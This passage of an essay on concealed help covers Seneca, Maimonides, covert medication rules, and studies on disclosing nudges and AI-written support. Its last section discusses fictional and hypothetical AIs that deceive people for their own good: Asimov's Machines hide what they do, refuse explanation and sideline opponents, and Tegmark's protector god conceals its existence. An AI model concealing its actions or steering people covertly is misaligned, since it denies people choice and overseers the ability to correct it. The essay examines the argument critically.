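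| Kind of help | What the recipient does not know | What asking would reveal | Is anyone deceived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled: a tip inside a story | That the friend meant it as help | Everything, if the friend is honest | No, unless she made the story up |
| Anonymous: cash through the door | Who gave it | Perhaps nothing more, since the giver can decline to come forward | Not usually |
| Concealed: a bill paid in silence | That anyone helped | Everything, but the recipient has no reason to ask | Not by silence alone |
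| Protected by a lie: "the company let us off" | That anyone helped, and that the explanation is false | Nothing, from the helper | Yes |

The neighbour with the cash knows that somebody has helped him, so he can feel grateful, and he can give the money away if he doesn't want it. The wife whose husband paid the bill can do neither because she doesn't know about it, although nobody has told her anything untrue.

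Concealing help easily leads to lying. A husband who has secretly paid the electricity bill can keep quiet until his wife remarks that the company seems to have forgotten about them. He must then tell her, change the subject or say something false. If he is determined that she will never find out, he has in effect already decided to lie.

A person can also deceive someone without speaking to them. The actor in the speech experiments did this when she disguised advice as a nervous question to the experimenter. A friend who really does always write the ending first can say so without pretending.

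### Money under the pillow

In his treatise *On Benefits*, the Roman philosopher Seneca says that all writers on ethics teach the same rule. People should confer honours in public, but when they help someone in poverty or disgrace, only the recipient should know. Seneca adds that the giver must sometimes deceive even the recipient.

His example is the philosopher Arcesilaus, whose friend was poor and ill and hid both facts. Arcesilaus secretly put a bag of money under the friend's pillow, so that the man would seem to have found what he needed instead of receiving it. In the table's terms this is concealed help, but Arcesilaus went beyond silence by making the money look like a find.

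Seneca imagines someone objecting that the friend ought to know who helped him. He answers that the friend can guess later, once Arcesilaus has given him much more, or, better still, that he need never know he received anything. When the objector insists, Seneca asks, "Is it a debtor that you seek for?" and whether he would refuse to save a man's life in the dark.

Seneca limits secret help, however, to people who need it, are ashamed to take it, and would be hurt by it if the giver did not hide it. When none of this is true, he thinks a giver may reasonably want to see the recipient's pleasure. Most of his advice is about giving openly, promptly and with kind words, and never reminding the recipient of the help.

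A few chapters later Seneca seems to contradict himself. Discussing gifts from tyrants and pirates, he argues that nobody owes anything for a gift they had no power to refuse, and he tells the giver to "arrange matters so that I have the power of saying 'No.'" Arcesilaus's friend had no such power. The two passages agree about debt, since Arcesilaus did not want a debtor and, on this argument, did not get one. They are harder to reconcile when Seneca adds that a gift forced on someone is no benefit at all. His best defence is probably that the tyrant's victim objects to the giver, whereas the friend objected only to others knowing that he was poor. The friend could also have left the money in the bag.

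### Eight levels of charity

*Gifts to the Poor*, a section of Maimonides's twelfth-century code of Jewish law, the *Mishneh Torah*, ranks eight ways of giving. Several levels depend on whether the giver knows who receives the gift and whether the recipient knows who gave it.

| Level | How the person gives |
|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | A gift, a loan, a partnership or a job that saves someone from having to ask for alms |
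| 2 | Neither giver nor recipient knows who the other is |
| 3 | The giver knows who receives, but the recipient does not know who gave |
| 4 | The recipient knows who gave, but the giver does not know who receives |
| 5 | By hand, before the poor person asks |
| 6 | By hand, after the poor person asks |
| 7 | Less than is fitting, but pleasantly |
| 8 | With sadness |

For the second level, Maimonides cites a chamber in the Temple where people secretly left money and poor people from distinguished families secretly took it. For the third, he cites sages who threw coins into poor people's doorways. A note to the translation retells the Talmud's story of one of them, Mar Ukva, who hid in a hot oven when a poor man ran out to see who had given him the money. He explained that it was better to throw oneself into an oven than to embarrass someone in public.

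The giver does not hide the gift itself in any of the eight levels. The poor man in the doorway knows that the coins are charity, but not who gave them. The highest level doesn't depend on secrecy. According to an annotated translation on My Jewish Learning, a loan ranks above an outright gift because it does not shame the poor person, and a partnership ranks higher than either. A business partner knows all the terms, but nobody has to call the arrangement charity. This is close to unlabelled help, and it ranks above anonymous help.

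In both works, secrecy protects the recipient from shame and also protects the giver's motive. Maimonides praises giving in which neither side knows who the other is, because such a giver acts only for the sake of the commandment. Seneca tells givers who want recognition that they enjoy being seen to do good more than doing it.

The concern with motive may explain much of the admiration for secret giving, and it has little to do with the recipient. In *Maimonides' Ladder* (2019), De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues asked Americans to judge donors who could hide or reveal their own identity and the beneficiary's. In the first experiment, 358 people read about $50 gifts to hurricane victims. Across the first two experiments, participants rated a donor as most charitable when neither side knew the other, less so when the donor knew the beneficiary, and less again when the beneficiary knew the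 donor. In a later experiment, even a gift a hundred times larger did not make up for the donor revealing his identity. But when participants imagined being the beneficiary, they preferred gifts that they disapproved of as observers. The researchers argue that secret giving is good evidence of a generous character because the donor can expect nothing back. That evidence is useful to someone choosing a friend or an ally, but it does not show that recipients are better off not knowing.

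Both writers also prefer help that comes before the person asks, because asking is humiliating. This seems to conflict with Harari and Amir's finding that workers felt more threatened by unrequested help, but a poor man learns nothing new about himself from an offer, because he already knows he is poor and dreads saying so.

Maimonides and Seneca both reject help that humiliates. Maimonides says that a person who gives a thousand gold pieces with a sour face loses the merit of the gift, and he forbids shaming or shouting at the poor. Seneca describes a man who wanted to be handed back to his enemies because his rescuer boasted so often of having saved him. Neither writer defends secrecy that serves the giver. Maimonides also says that people should give to a charity fund only if its manager is trustworthy, wise and competent, since donors who cannot see where their money goes depend on the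 manager.

### What the recipient could object to

Suppose Arcesilaus's friend finds out about the purse. He could complain that Arcesilaus deceived him, that he never had the chance to refuse, and that he thought he was lucky when he was living on charity.

The usual answer to the charge of deception is that tact is not deceit, because people do not have to explain their motives to each other. A host who seats a shy guest next to a kind one says nothing false, and a guest who works it out has no grievance. This answer holds for unlabelled help and for most silence about small favours. It fails for Arcesilaus's purse, because he meant his friend to believe something untrue. Seneca recognises the deception and argues that it was justified, which is harder to show and depends on the details of the case.

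A defender can argue that the friend lost nothing of value when he lost the chance to refuse, because he wanted the money and would have harmed himself by turning it down only out of false shame. This may well be true of the friend, but the argument is persuasive only if the helper knows why the person would refuse. People refuse help for many reasons that they don't announce. They may distrust the giver, want to find out whether they can manage alone, or think that someone else needs it more. An open offer brings these reasons out, but a helper who conceals the help has to guess at them, and the recipient can't correct a wrong guess.

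The kind of help matters here. People can decide what to do with money or a tip in a story, but a drug in their dinner takes effect whatever they would have decided.

The best reply to the objection that hidden help gives people a false picture of their own achievements is that nobody has an accurate one. Every success rests partly on help that the person never saw, such as a teacher who marked generously or an examiner in a good mood, so one more hidden favour makes little difference. A false picture may even be useful if, as Girme and colleagues suggested, people who credit themselves with a success keep trying.

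The reply answers the worry about vanity but not a practical one. People use their past successes to judge what they can do next, so a favour that replaced their own work misleads them. When Tom does the housework, Maria's exam result is still a fair measure of her ability, because he gave her only time. If he rewrote her essay while she slept, the mark would give her a false idea of her ability, and she might choose a course based on it. Seneca blames ingratitude partly on people's habit of believing that they earned whatever they have, a mistake that recipients of secret help make through no fault of their own.

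### An unmentioned chore and a secret word with an employer

A husband empties the bins every week, though it is his wife's turn, and doesn't mention it. Almost nothing about this is objectionable. She can see that the bins are empty, she will get a straight answer if she asks, and she can tell him to stop. Quite possibly she already knows, and he suspects that she does. De Freitas and colleagues found that observers thought a donation more charitable when giver and recipient each knew who the other was but weren't sure the other knew than when both identities were openly known. That result may not carry over from donations to marriages, but many couples would recognise the arrangement.

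The chore becomes harder to defend if he keeps a private tally and brings it up in a quarrel two years later. Seneca treats a reminder of a favour as a demand for repayment, and he would be asking her to repay favours she never had the chance to decline. The purpose of the chore also matters. A spouse who quietly clears out a diabetic partner's biscuits is managing that partner, not just sparing them work.

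Suppose a father, without telling his adult daughter, persuades an old friend to give her a job. She believes the firm chose her over the other applicants. If she would have refused out of embarrassment, the father can use Seneca's defence. But if she would have refused because she thinks such favours unfair, the refusal would have mattered a good deal to her. The other applicants also lose something, and they did not agree to the arrangement.

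Her false belief about how she got the job harms her. She may turn down other work, or apply for promotion too early, because she trusts a judgement of her ability that nobody made. If she learns the truth after five years, she will wonder about everything else she thought she had won, and she will have little reason to believe her father's assurance that this was the only time. He could reply that most people get jobs through somebody they know, but that is a good reason to introduce her to his friend and a poor reason to hide it. Openly helping someone into work belongs to Maimonides's highest level of charity, and if the father fears that the offer will sound as if he doubts her, he can word it carefully, as the actor did in the third speech experiment.

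### Medicine hidden in food

Care staff sometimes hide a crushed tablet in a resident's food because the resident refuses to take it. This overrides the resident's refusal, so the first question under English rules is whether the resident has the mental capacity to refuse.

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, others must assume that a person has capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision in question, unless someone establishes that they do not. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate a choice. An unwise decision is not enough to show this, so a foolish refusal still counts in law if the adult has capacity.

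The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes guidance for health and care services in England, advises that staff should not give medicine covertly to a care home resident who has capacity to decide about their treatment. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care services, adds that the right to refuse holds even if staff or family think the refusal is unwise.

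The CQC considers hidden medicine likely to be appropriate for a resident who lacks capacity only if the person actively refuses it and the medicine is essential to their health and wellbeing. Staff must first try to find out why the person is refusing, and try every less restrictive option. NICE's *Quality statement 6* reserves the practice for exceptional circumstances and requires a "best interests" meeting beforehand. Care staff, the prescriber, a pharmacist and someone who can speak for the resident, such as a relative or an independent advocate, decide together whether to go ahead. In an emergency, a quicker discussion is enough until they can hold the full meeting.

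The Act tells them what to consider, including the person's beliefs and values, their past and present wishes, anything the person wrote down while they had capacity, and whether they are likely to regain it. NICE's *A quick guide for care home managers and home care managers* tells them to check for an advance decision, and to ask whether the prescriber could stop the medicine or give it in another form.

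They must then record the decision and a plan, and keep reviewing whether the resident still needs medicine in this form. The CQC requires a separate decision for each medicine and each change of dose, and wants the practice to last as short a time as possible. If a person's capacity comes and goes, staff may hide the medicine only while the person lacks capacity. The pharmacist is involved partly because hiding medicine can itself be dangerous. For example, crushing a tablet designed to release its drug over 24 hours can cause an overdose. Inspectors enforce these rules. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes a nursing home that the CQC rated inadequate, partly because its records did not always contain proper capacity assessments and best-interests decisions for hidden medicines.

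Under these rules, staff hide the medicine from the resident, but almost everyone else involved in the decision knows about it. Other people examine the reasons for hiding it, including someone whose role is to argue the resident's side. The meeting and the written record partly make up for the fact that the resident cannot effectively refuse. The father who arranged the job had nobody to check his reasoning.

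Secrecy of this sort is hard to end, even with safeguards. In 2024 the Court of Appeal, in *Re A (Covert Medication: Residence)*, considered the case of a woman born in 1998 with a mild learning disability, autism and a condition that kept her from going through puberty without hormone treatment. She refused the treatment, and the courts found she lacked capacity to decide about it. From December 2020, with a judge's permission, staff at her care home offered her the tablets every day and crushed them into her food when she said no.

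The treatment worked, and she went through puberty. But the judge had also kept the order from the woman's mother, in case she told her daughter, so for two years the court held hearings that the mother and her lawyers did not know about. Because everyone at those hearings agreed, there was nobody to appeal. A second judge, Mr Justice Poole, wrote in 2022 that the plan's success had created the problem of how to end it.

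In 2024 the judge decided that she should go home and be told what had happened. Her specialist had warned that telling her would be like deliberately stepping on a landmine. The judge thought that she would probably find out anyway, because a single mistake would be enough to reveal it, and that it would be better for her to hear it in a planned way. He also thought that honesty offered the best chance that she would agree to take the medicine herself. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

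Martin (2024), a clinical psychologist who observed the hearing that October, reports that the woman had been home for three months and was taking the tablets by choice, contrary to what the public bodies had predicted. One blood test had not shown the expected hormone levels, but she had been ill at the time and her doctor advised against drawing conclusions from it. She had also gone back to her mother, which may have mattered more than the honesty. The judge also passed on a complaint from the family that nobody should have given her the medicine secretly, even though she was now taking it willingly.

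### When concealment is easier to defend

Concealment is easiest to defend when little is at stake, because a helper who guesses wrong about a chore can put it right with an apology. It is also easier to defend when the recipient chose the relationship, because people who marry or make friends expect some unannounced kindness and can object to it or leave. This defence is weaker for the daughter, who did not choose her father, and for the resident, who may not have chosen the care home. It is weaker still when the helper has power over the recipient.

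The helper should also have good reason to think that the recipient would approve of both the help and the secrecy. How the recipient has reacted to similar favours before is evidence of this. Seneca advises giving people what they will later be glad to have received, but that test is too easy to pass. The daughter may be glad of the job because she now has it, and still be angry about the phone call. Often the helper can ask in advance, in general terms, whether she minds.

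The most useful safeguard is for the helper to be ready to tell the truth if asked. The recipient can then find out about the help by asking, object to it and refuse it next time, and the helper has a reason to avoid doing anything that would be embarrassing to admit. Arcesilaus could have met this condition by admitting the purse was from him if his friend had ever asked where it came from.

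## Whether disclosure removes the benefit

If help does as much good once the recipient knows about it, a helper can tell the truth when asked without reducing the benefit, and nobody has to choose between helping people and being open with them.

Disclosure could stop help from working, which would lower *b*, the benefit of the help itself. Or it could leave that benefit intact but hurt the recipient, which would add *c*, the harm of noticing the help. When a wife learns that her husband paid the electricity bill, the lights stay on, so only *c* is in question. When someone learns that a stranger's kind letter came from a template, they may lose the comfort it gave them, which would lower *b*.

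None of the experiments on invisible support described so far revealed hidden help to some recipients and not to others. Researchers in two related fields have made that kind of comparison many times. Behavioural economists have told some people that someone was steering their choices, and psychologists have told some people that an AI wrote the message comforting them.

### Telling people about a nudge

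A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. The usual example is a default, the option that takes effect if people do nothing. Many more staff contribute to a pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out. The philosopher Luc Bovens thought that such methods "work best in the dark", and in 2011 a House of Lords committee worried that full openness might limit their effect. They had some reason from psychology to think so, since people tend to resist when they feel that someone is restricting their freedom to choose.

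Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Warning*. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, aged about 50 on average. (The paper gives the sample size as both 758 and 1,027.) They filled in a hypothetical form saying whether they would want each of five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube, if they were close to death. The researchers had already ticked answers on the form, which favoured prolonging life for some participants, chosen at random, and comfort for the others.

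Half of the participants read about the ticked answers before they started, and half after they finished. Both groups also learned that other people had the opposite answers ticked, so nobody had reason to take theirs as a recommendation. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| What people knew | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Gap |
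|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the default yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Told before the first form | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Told after the first form, then given a blank one | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The default still worked after a warning, but its effect was about two-fifths smaller. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can be open "with little diminution" in the effect, which is a generous reading of their results. With a warning, the default had a statistically significant effect on the average of the five treatments, but among the individual treatments the effect was significant only for dialysis.

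The warning seems to have mattered most where the default pulled people away from what they wanted. About 80% of participants said that their overall goal was comfort. Among those whose form favoured prolonging life, the warning raised the share choosing comfort by 11 points. Among those whose form favoured comfort, that share rose by about 4 points, so the warning did not make people resist the default. People may have used the warning to correct a push in the wrong direction and ignored it when the push suited them. If so, disclosure would mostly undo help that recipients had reason to reject, which is good news for an honest helper. But no group received a form with nothing ticked, so the results can't show how far either default moved people from the answer they would have given without one.

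The choices in that study were also imaginary, and its participants were unusually well educated. *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment with real contributions to reducing carbon emissions and between 210 and 333 people in each main comparison. Setting a default amount raised contributions. Telling people that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both made no significant difference.

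*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Open nudges influenced people's actual choices slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Openness had no reliable effect on how people felt about the nudge. Unwelcome reactions, such as a sense of lost freedom, were 0.05 standard deviations higher with open nudges, a trivial difference that may be due to chance.

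The small advantage for openness may not be real. Small studies found bigger advantages than large ones, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Two corrections for this gave effects of −0.09 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero, while a third gave 0.40. In the studies that also included a group without any nudge, open and covert nudges worked equally well. Some of the studies that most favoured openness used messages that asked participants to help the researchers, which is a second nudge.

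Disclosure probably makes little difference to how well defaults work, though the lower end of the corrected estimates, −0.27, would be a real loss. About 88% of the results concerned defaults, and only two came from field experiments with real consequences, both about food, where the difference was 0.02. Applying the finding to other kinds of help would be a large extrapolation.

The extension is especially doubtful for help that makes people feel incompetent. A default works largely through inertia, which persists even when pointed out. A default also implies no judgment of the person, because everyone who opens the form sees the same boxes ticked. The nudge experiments therefore show that *b* can persist after disclosure, but they provide almost no evidence about *c*.

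### Telling people who wrote the message

Experiments on AI-written support come closer to comfort between partners, but the recipient always knows that they are getting support. The researchers vary what they tell the recipient about who wrote it. Labelling an AI's message as a person's is a lie about the source of the help, not a way of hiding the help. If people value the message less when it is honestly labelled, the drop measures how much of the comfort depended on believing a person wrote it. It does not show that they would have been better off not noticing the message.

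In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe an emotionally difficult situation and showed them a reply from either another person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. They labelled replies as human or AI independently of who had written them. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard by any reply they thought an AI had written. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the human and AI replies did equally well when both were correctly labelled, so disclosure removed the AI's advantage.

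*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI wrote every reply, so only the label differed. People who believed a person had written their reply found it more empathic and supportive than those who believed an AI had. They also felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The label mattered most for replies that stressed shared feeling and care.

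Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first of these studies with a newer AI model as a class project and found a slightly larger effect. Both groups still rated the reply above 8 out of 10 on average. The label made no reliable difference to how well people thought the writer understood them, but it lowered their sense that the writer shared their feelings and wanted to help.

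Other experiments found smaller penalties, including some that asked people to judge advice on paper.

| Experiment | People compared | Effect of an AI label, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 | −0.34 (empathy) |
| Zhao | 272 | −0.47 (empathy) |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* | 700 | −0.27 (empathy) |
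| Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, AI-written texts | 486 | about −0.2 (overall quality) |

The last of these is based on relationship advice written by people and by GPT-4. The label's effect did not meet the strict threshold that Festor and colleagues had set, and they concluded that there was limited evidence of bias against AI. On average, AI-written advice scored 3.91 out of 5 and human advice scored 3.64 when both were labelled correctly. But the raters only imagined receiving the advice, and the researchers had picked texts that earlier readers thought sounded most human.

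These penalties are about as large as the AI's advantage in writing. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent meta-analysis that puts the advantage of short AI-written replies over human ones at 0.55 standard deviations. Subtracting a label penalty of 0.34 leaves 0.21, and subtracting 0.47 leaves 0.08. The subtraction is crude because the numbers come from different people and questions, but it fits the finding that AI and human replies do about equally well when correctly labelled.

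Admitting that an AI only helped may put readers off as much as admitting that it did everything. In the study of medical advice, readers found advice from "human + AI" less reliable than advice from a human, and less empathic by 0.26 standard deviations. They found it no more empathic than advice from an AI alone. People who let an AI draft their condolences therefore have a reason to keep quiet about it, and this study suggests they would get no credit for carefully checking the draft before sending it.

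### Choosing the helper

When people know who is helping them, they can also choose their helper, and that choice seems to affect how good the help feels. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes four studies in which participants chose between human and AI replies, with the true author always named. They chose humans more often but gave higher ratings to AI replies when they chose those. Only people who had chosen a source rated its replies, so the AI's higher ratings may reflect the views of people who favor AI.

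Earlier studies that found a general preference for AI replies had mostly hidden the source or let people have the one they wanted. Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI about a recent emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one, told them which it was, and had them chat for five minutes. Among the 944 people who had shared an experience and remained after exclusions, only those who had preferred the AI rated its support above a person's.

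For a helper considering hiding their help, this result matters more than the average size of the label penalty. Disclosure let these people decide whether they wanted the help, and those who did viewed it more favorably. People can't make that choice when the help is hidden from them.

Like the defaults, the help influenced people even when they knew what they were dealing with. After five minutes with an AI, even participants who had wanted a person became more willing to choose an AI next time. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day for 28 days, and their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, though only when the conversations were personal. Disclosure may therefore preserve both the benefit of the help and this shift in preference.

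### When the recipient fears being judged

The AI label can also help recipients by removing the fear that the helper thinks badly of them, which resembles the message of incompetence that help can send. In a survey and two experiments with 1,894 people in total, Shi and colleagues found that participants expected more emotional support from a person than from an AI, but also much more judgement.

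In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) tested how believing that support comes from an AI affects people's distress. In their first experiment, 600 employed Americans imagined arriving late for work because of a traffic jam and listened to a recording of a supervisor being rude to them. They wrote about it to a coworker or an AI system, then heard a supportive message, the same recording in both cases. Those who thought it came from an AI worried less about being judged by the helper (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale). They were also less anxious (3.19 against 3.73) and less stressed.

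A second experiment, with 1,099 people, added a human stranger from a support hotline. The stranger did no better than the coworker, and the AI again did better than both, so familiarity with the helper doesn't explain the result.

The advantage shrank when the support was real. In the third experiment, 448 people described a bad encounter they had had and got a live reply from either a person or a chatbot. They again feared the AI's judgement less than a person's, by 0.43 standard deviations, but the two groups did not differ in negative mood, anxiety or stress. Raveendhran and Foulk had not predicted an overall difference, because the quality of the replies varied, and they report an indirect effect through lower fear. As in the speech experiments, that calculation is weakened because the researchers did not randomly assign the fear.

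These results seem to contradict those of Rubin and colleagues, who found that the human label left people feeling better. The stories people told may explain part of the difference. Someone whose boss has just scolded them has a reason to fear another critic, whereas someone sharing an experience of their own choosing may mostly want company. If that is right, disclosing an AI source lowers *b* when people want to feel cared for and lowers *c* when they feel exposed. Nobody has tested both situations in one experiment.

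Help with a task may work differently, since workers in Harari and Amir's study felt threatened by ChatGPT's help too. People may not mind an AI knowing that their boss was rude to them but still dislike needing one to do their job. All of these studies compare one visible helper with another, so they can't show whether recipients would have been better off not knowing about the help.

### Finding out afterwards

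There is much less evidence about people who learn later that someone helped or steered them without their knowledge. The best comes from the participants whom Loewenstein and colleagues told about the default only after the first form. They could have reversed their answers on a second, blank form, but a gap of 17 points shrank only to 11, so about two-thirds of the default's influence remained. Some may not have bothered to think again, and others may have wanted to look consistent. The experiment recorded their choices but not whether they resented being steered.

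Suspecting that an AI helped can have some of the same effect as finding out. Rubin and colleagues told some participants that a person had written to them and later asked how much they thought an AI had helped. The more they suspected it, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply, although the researchers had said nothing to suggest it. But some people may have suspected an AI because they already found the reply wooden. Zhao saw the same tendency in a much smaller sample, but it could easily have been due to chance. Zhao suggests that people may be growing used to others writing with AI.

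If the suspicion does lower the value of a message, it would also hurt people who never used an AI. A widow who knows that many condolence letters are partly machine-written may doubt one that a friend wrote without AI.

Evidence about how people react to much longer concealment comes only from single cases. The woman given hidden hormone tablets, for example, accepted them once she knew, but her family still resented the secrecy. The married people who may have been pleased to discover invisible support the next day had been unaware of it for only a few hours, so their reactions offer little reassurance about secrets kept for years.

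### Telling people whose competence is at stake

Suppose a nervous speaker overhears another student's advice, disguised as a question, as in Bolger and Amarel's experiments. Telling her at the time that the question was meant to help her makes the advice visible. Her reaction should depend on the wording, since visible advice did no harm in those experiments when it didn't imply that the recipient was incompetent. A bare announcement ("I said that to help you") would probably imply this, because she would ask herself why the other student thought she needed help.

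Telling her beforehand could avoid this. The warning about defaults went to everyone in the group, so it singled nobody out. Telling all the speakers that students in the waiting room sometimes pass on tips would likewise imply nothing about her in particular. This is a form of general disclosure, which means telling people that a kind of help is given without announcing each instance. But she may then hear advice in every remark, even when none was meant, and the AI studies suggest that suspicion alone can spoil a message.

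If the helper tells her only after the speech, this can't frighten her beforehand, and it doesn't undo any help the tip gave with the speech. But she may credit the tip instead of herself for her success and lose the long-term benefit that Girme and colleagues proposed, although she would have a more accurate idea of what she can do alone.

An experiment could test these predictions by giving every speaker the same disguised advice and telling some about the help beforehand, some at the time, some afterwards and some never. The researchers would need to measure distress before the speech, confidence before a second speech, and trust in the helper. Judging by the spread of distress ratings in Bolger and Amarel's second experiment, detecting a half-point difference between two groups would take about 270 people in each group, roughly as many as took part in all three of their experiments.

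## The argument that a superintelligence should help unnoticed

The idea that a very capable machine should help people without telling them is fifty years older than the research on invisible support. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, and small problems have appeared. A steel company has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a Spanish mercury mine is failing. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are ignoring the Machines' instructions.

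Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells Byerley that the Machines are causing the trouble. They have learned which executives disobey, and by how much, and they adjust their instructions to compensate. The losses fall on their opponents, who end up in jobs where they can do no harm. When Byerley asked the Machine for an explanation, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this as a refusal to explain. She thinks that people's pride would suffer if they knew how far the Machines ran their lives, and that the Machines must not make people unhappy.

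Calvin also has a second reason for their silence. People might be better off in a simple farming society, for example, but would fight the change if they saw it coming. The research on invisible support bears on the first reason, hurt pride, because hurt pride resembles the message of incompetence. Nothing in that research supports hiding a plan to keep people from resisting it.

In *Life 3.0*, a book about the future of AI, Tegmark (2017) describes a superintelligence he calls a protector god. It watches everyone and gives small nudges that nobody notices. It might prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that people put down to luck, or plant the idea for a useful invention in someone's sleep. It helps only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their lives. Tegmark contrasts it with a benevolent dictator, an AI that looks after people just as carefully but rules openly. According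 to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, most people under the dictator think its rule is a good thing.

| | What people know | Reason for hiding | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Machines | That the Machines plan the economy, but not that they ease out opponents | To spare people's pride and avoid resistance | Opponents lose their posts |
| Protector god | Little, and many doubt that it exists | To let people feel in control | It allows some suffering that it could prevent |
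| Benevolent dictator | That an AI rules them | None, since it doesn't hide | Many people find life pleasant but pointless |

### Genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of superintelligence that act in the world. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad goals on its own, possibly for a very long time. Despite the name, it need not rule anybody. According to *Superintelligence 15*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, an AI that worked in an office would count as a sovereign.

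A genie can't help its owner unnoticed, because the owner has asked for the help. Tom could order a genie to get Maria through her interview without her knowledge, but then Tom would be the hidden helper, using the genie as his instrument. Maria could also order it to help her from now on and never mention it. A genie that obeyed such an open-ended command would effectively be a sovereign. So only a sovereign could decide for itself to help people unnoticed.

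Bostrom thinks there is less difference than there seems between a genie, which carries out commands, and a sovereign, which acts without waiting for them. A sovereign could aim to do whatever people would have told a genie to do, and a superintelligent genie could predict its next command, so it is unclear what anyone gains by making it wait. Someone who favours hidden help can use this to argue that the help is only what people would have asked for. But waiting for a command lets recipients know that help is coming and gives them a chance to refuse it.

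### The argument

Neither Asimov nor Tegmark sets out a formal argument, and Tegmark presents the protector god as one possible future among many, with drawbacks. A defender who wanted to build the case on the psychology of support could put it like this:

1. Noticed help often makes people feel incompetent.
2. Unnoticed help gives the benefit of help without that cost.
3. The same holds when the helper is a superintelligence.
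4. A benevolent helper should choose the way of helping that does most good, unless a stronger reason forbids it.

Therefore a superintelligence should help people without their noticing.

The evidence supports premise 1 only for help that implies the recipient can't cope, since open advice did no harm in the speech experiments when the adviser removed that implication. Premise 2 is shakier, because the larger bar-examination study did not find the benefit that the smaller one found, and unnoticed help brings no gratitude or closeness. Premise 3 has no direct evidence, because nobody has studied help from a superintelligence.

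### From partners to a superintelligence

The closest evidence on premise 3 comes from studies of chatbots, and it is mixed. People found unrequested help with work about as threatening from ChatGPT as from a colleague, but people upset by someone's rudeness were less afraid of being judged by an AI than by a person. A superintelligence would differ from a chatbot, and even more from a husband, in ways that could make help that people notice hurt less or more.

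Noticing help from a superintelligence might hurt less because a superintelligence is not a peer. In the speech experiments, the adviser seemed to be a fellow student, so a woman who needed advice had reason to think she was behind. *Superintelligence 15* counts pocket calculators as superintelligent within their narrow field, and hardly anyone feels stupid for using one. If people came to see a superintelligence as they see a calculator, then *c*, the harm of noticing help, would be close to zero. Premise 1 would then be false for its help, and there would be no reason to hide that help.

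Unlike a calculator, which outdoes people at something few of them take pride in, a superintelligence would outdo them at nearly everything. Tegmark imagines that many people under the benevolent dictator would feel their lives were meaningless. They could do science or climb rocks, but they would know that the AI had already made every discovery worth making and that any challenge was only entertainment. This is conjecture, but it is easy to believe of, for example, a mathematician who has spent ten years on a problem.

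The mathematician loses the point of her work, which is a different trouble from the message of incompetence. She needn't feel that she is worse than her colleagues, since the AI has outdone them all. Hiding particular acts of help would not restore her feeling that her work matters, because she would still know that the AI could solve her problem in an afternoon. The AI would have to hide its own existence. Tegmark's protector god does this, and in the version he describes in most detail, it erases people's knowledge of it.

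Hiding the helper's existence goes far beyond anything in the research. Maria may not notice that Tom has done the housework, but she knows that he exists and would help her if she asked. A helper nobody believes in can't give people the belief that help is available, however much it does for them. Some people might get that belief from religion instead, and Tegmark notes that the protector god resembles what many believers already hope for. For everyone else, hiding the helper would remove that belief, which is the kind of support with the best record.

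Couples also choose each other and help each other in return, which may make support easier to accept. Nobody can do a superintelligence a comparable favour. People may find its help easier to accept because they feel no debt to something that needs nothing, or harder to accept because they can never repay it, as Harari and Amir suggested of ChatGPT. However, there is no particular reason to expect that giving unnoticed help would wear a machine down, as it can a spouse.

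A superintelligence should also be better than any spouse or stranger at helping openly. The actor in the speech experiments needed only a sentence to take the insult out of her advice. A superintelligence that could read a person well enough to help them unnoticed for years could surely find such a sentence too, so it would have less need to hide its help. A defender of hidden help can point out that no wording would remove the mathematician's sense of pointlessness, but that argument doesn't rest on the studies.

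Scale may matter more than any of this. Advice implies that a person is incompetent partly because it singles them out, and a default on everyone's form doesn't. If a superintelligence helped everyone, and everyone knew it, getting help would no more suggest that a person is incompetent than having running water does. Calvin's worry about pride concerns humanity as a whole. Byerley's first reaction is "How horrible!", and Calvin's is "Perhaps how wonderful!" Experiments on couples can't show whether people feel that kind of humiliation on behalf of their species.

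Help that differs from person to person can reveal unwelcome information. Suppose an AI gives one student a hint a week and another student ten. If the second student compares notes with the first, she may conclude that the AI thinks she needs more help.

### A lifetime of hidden help

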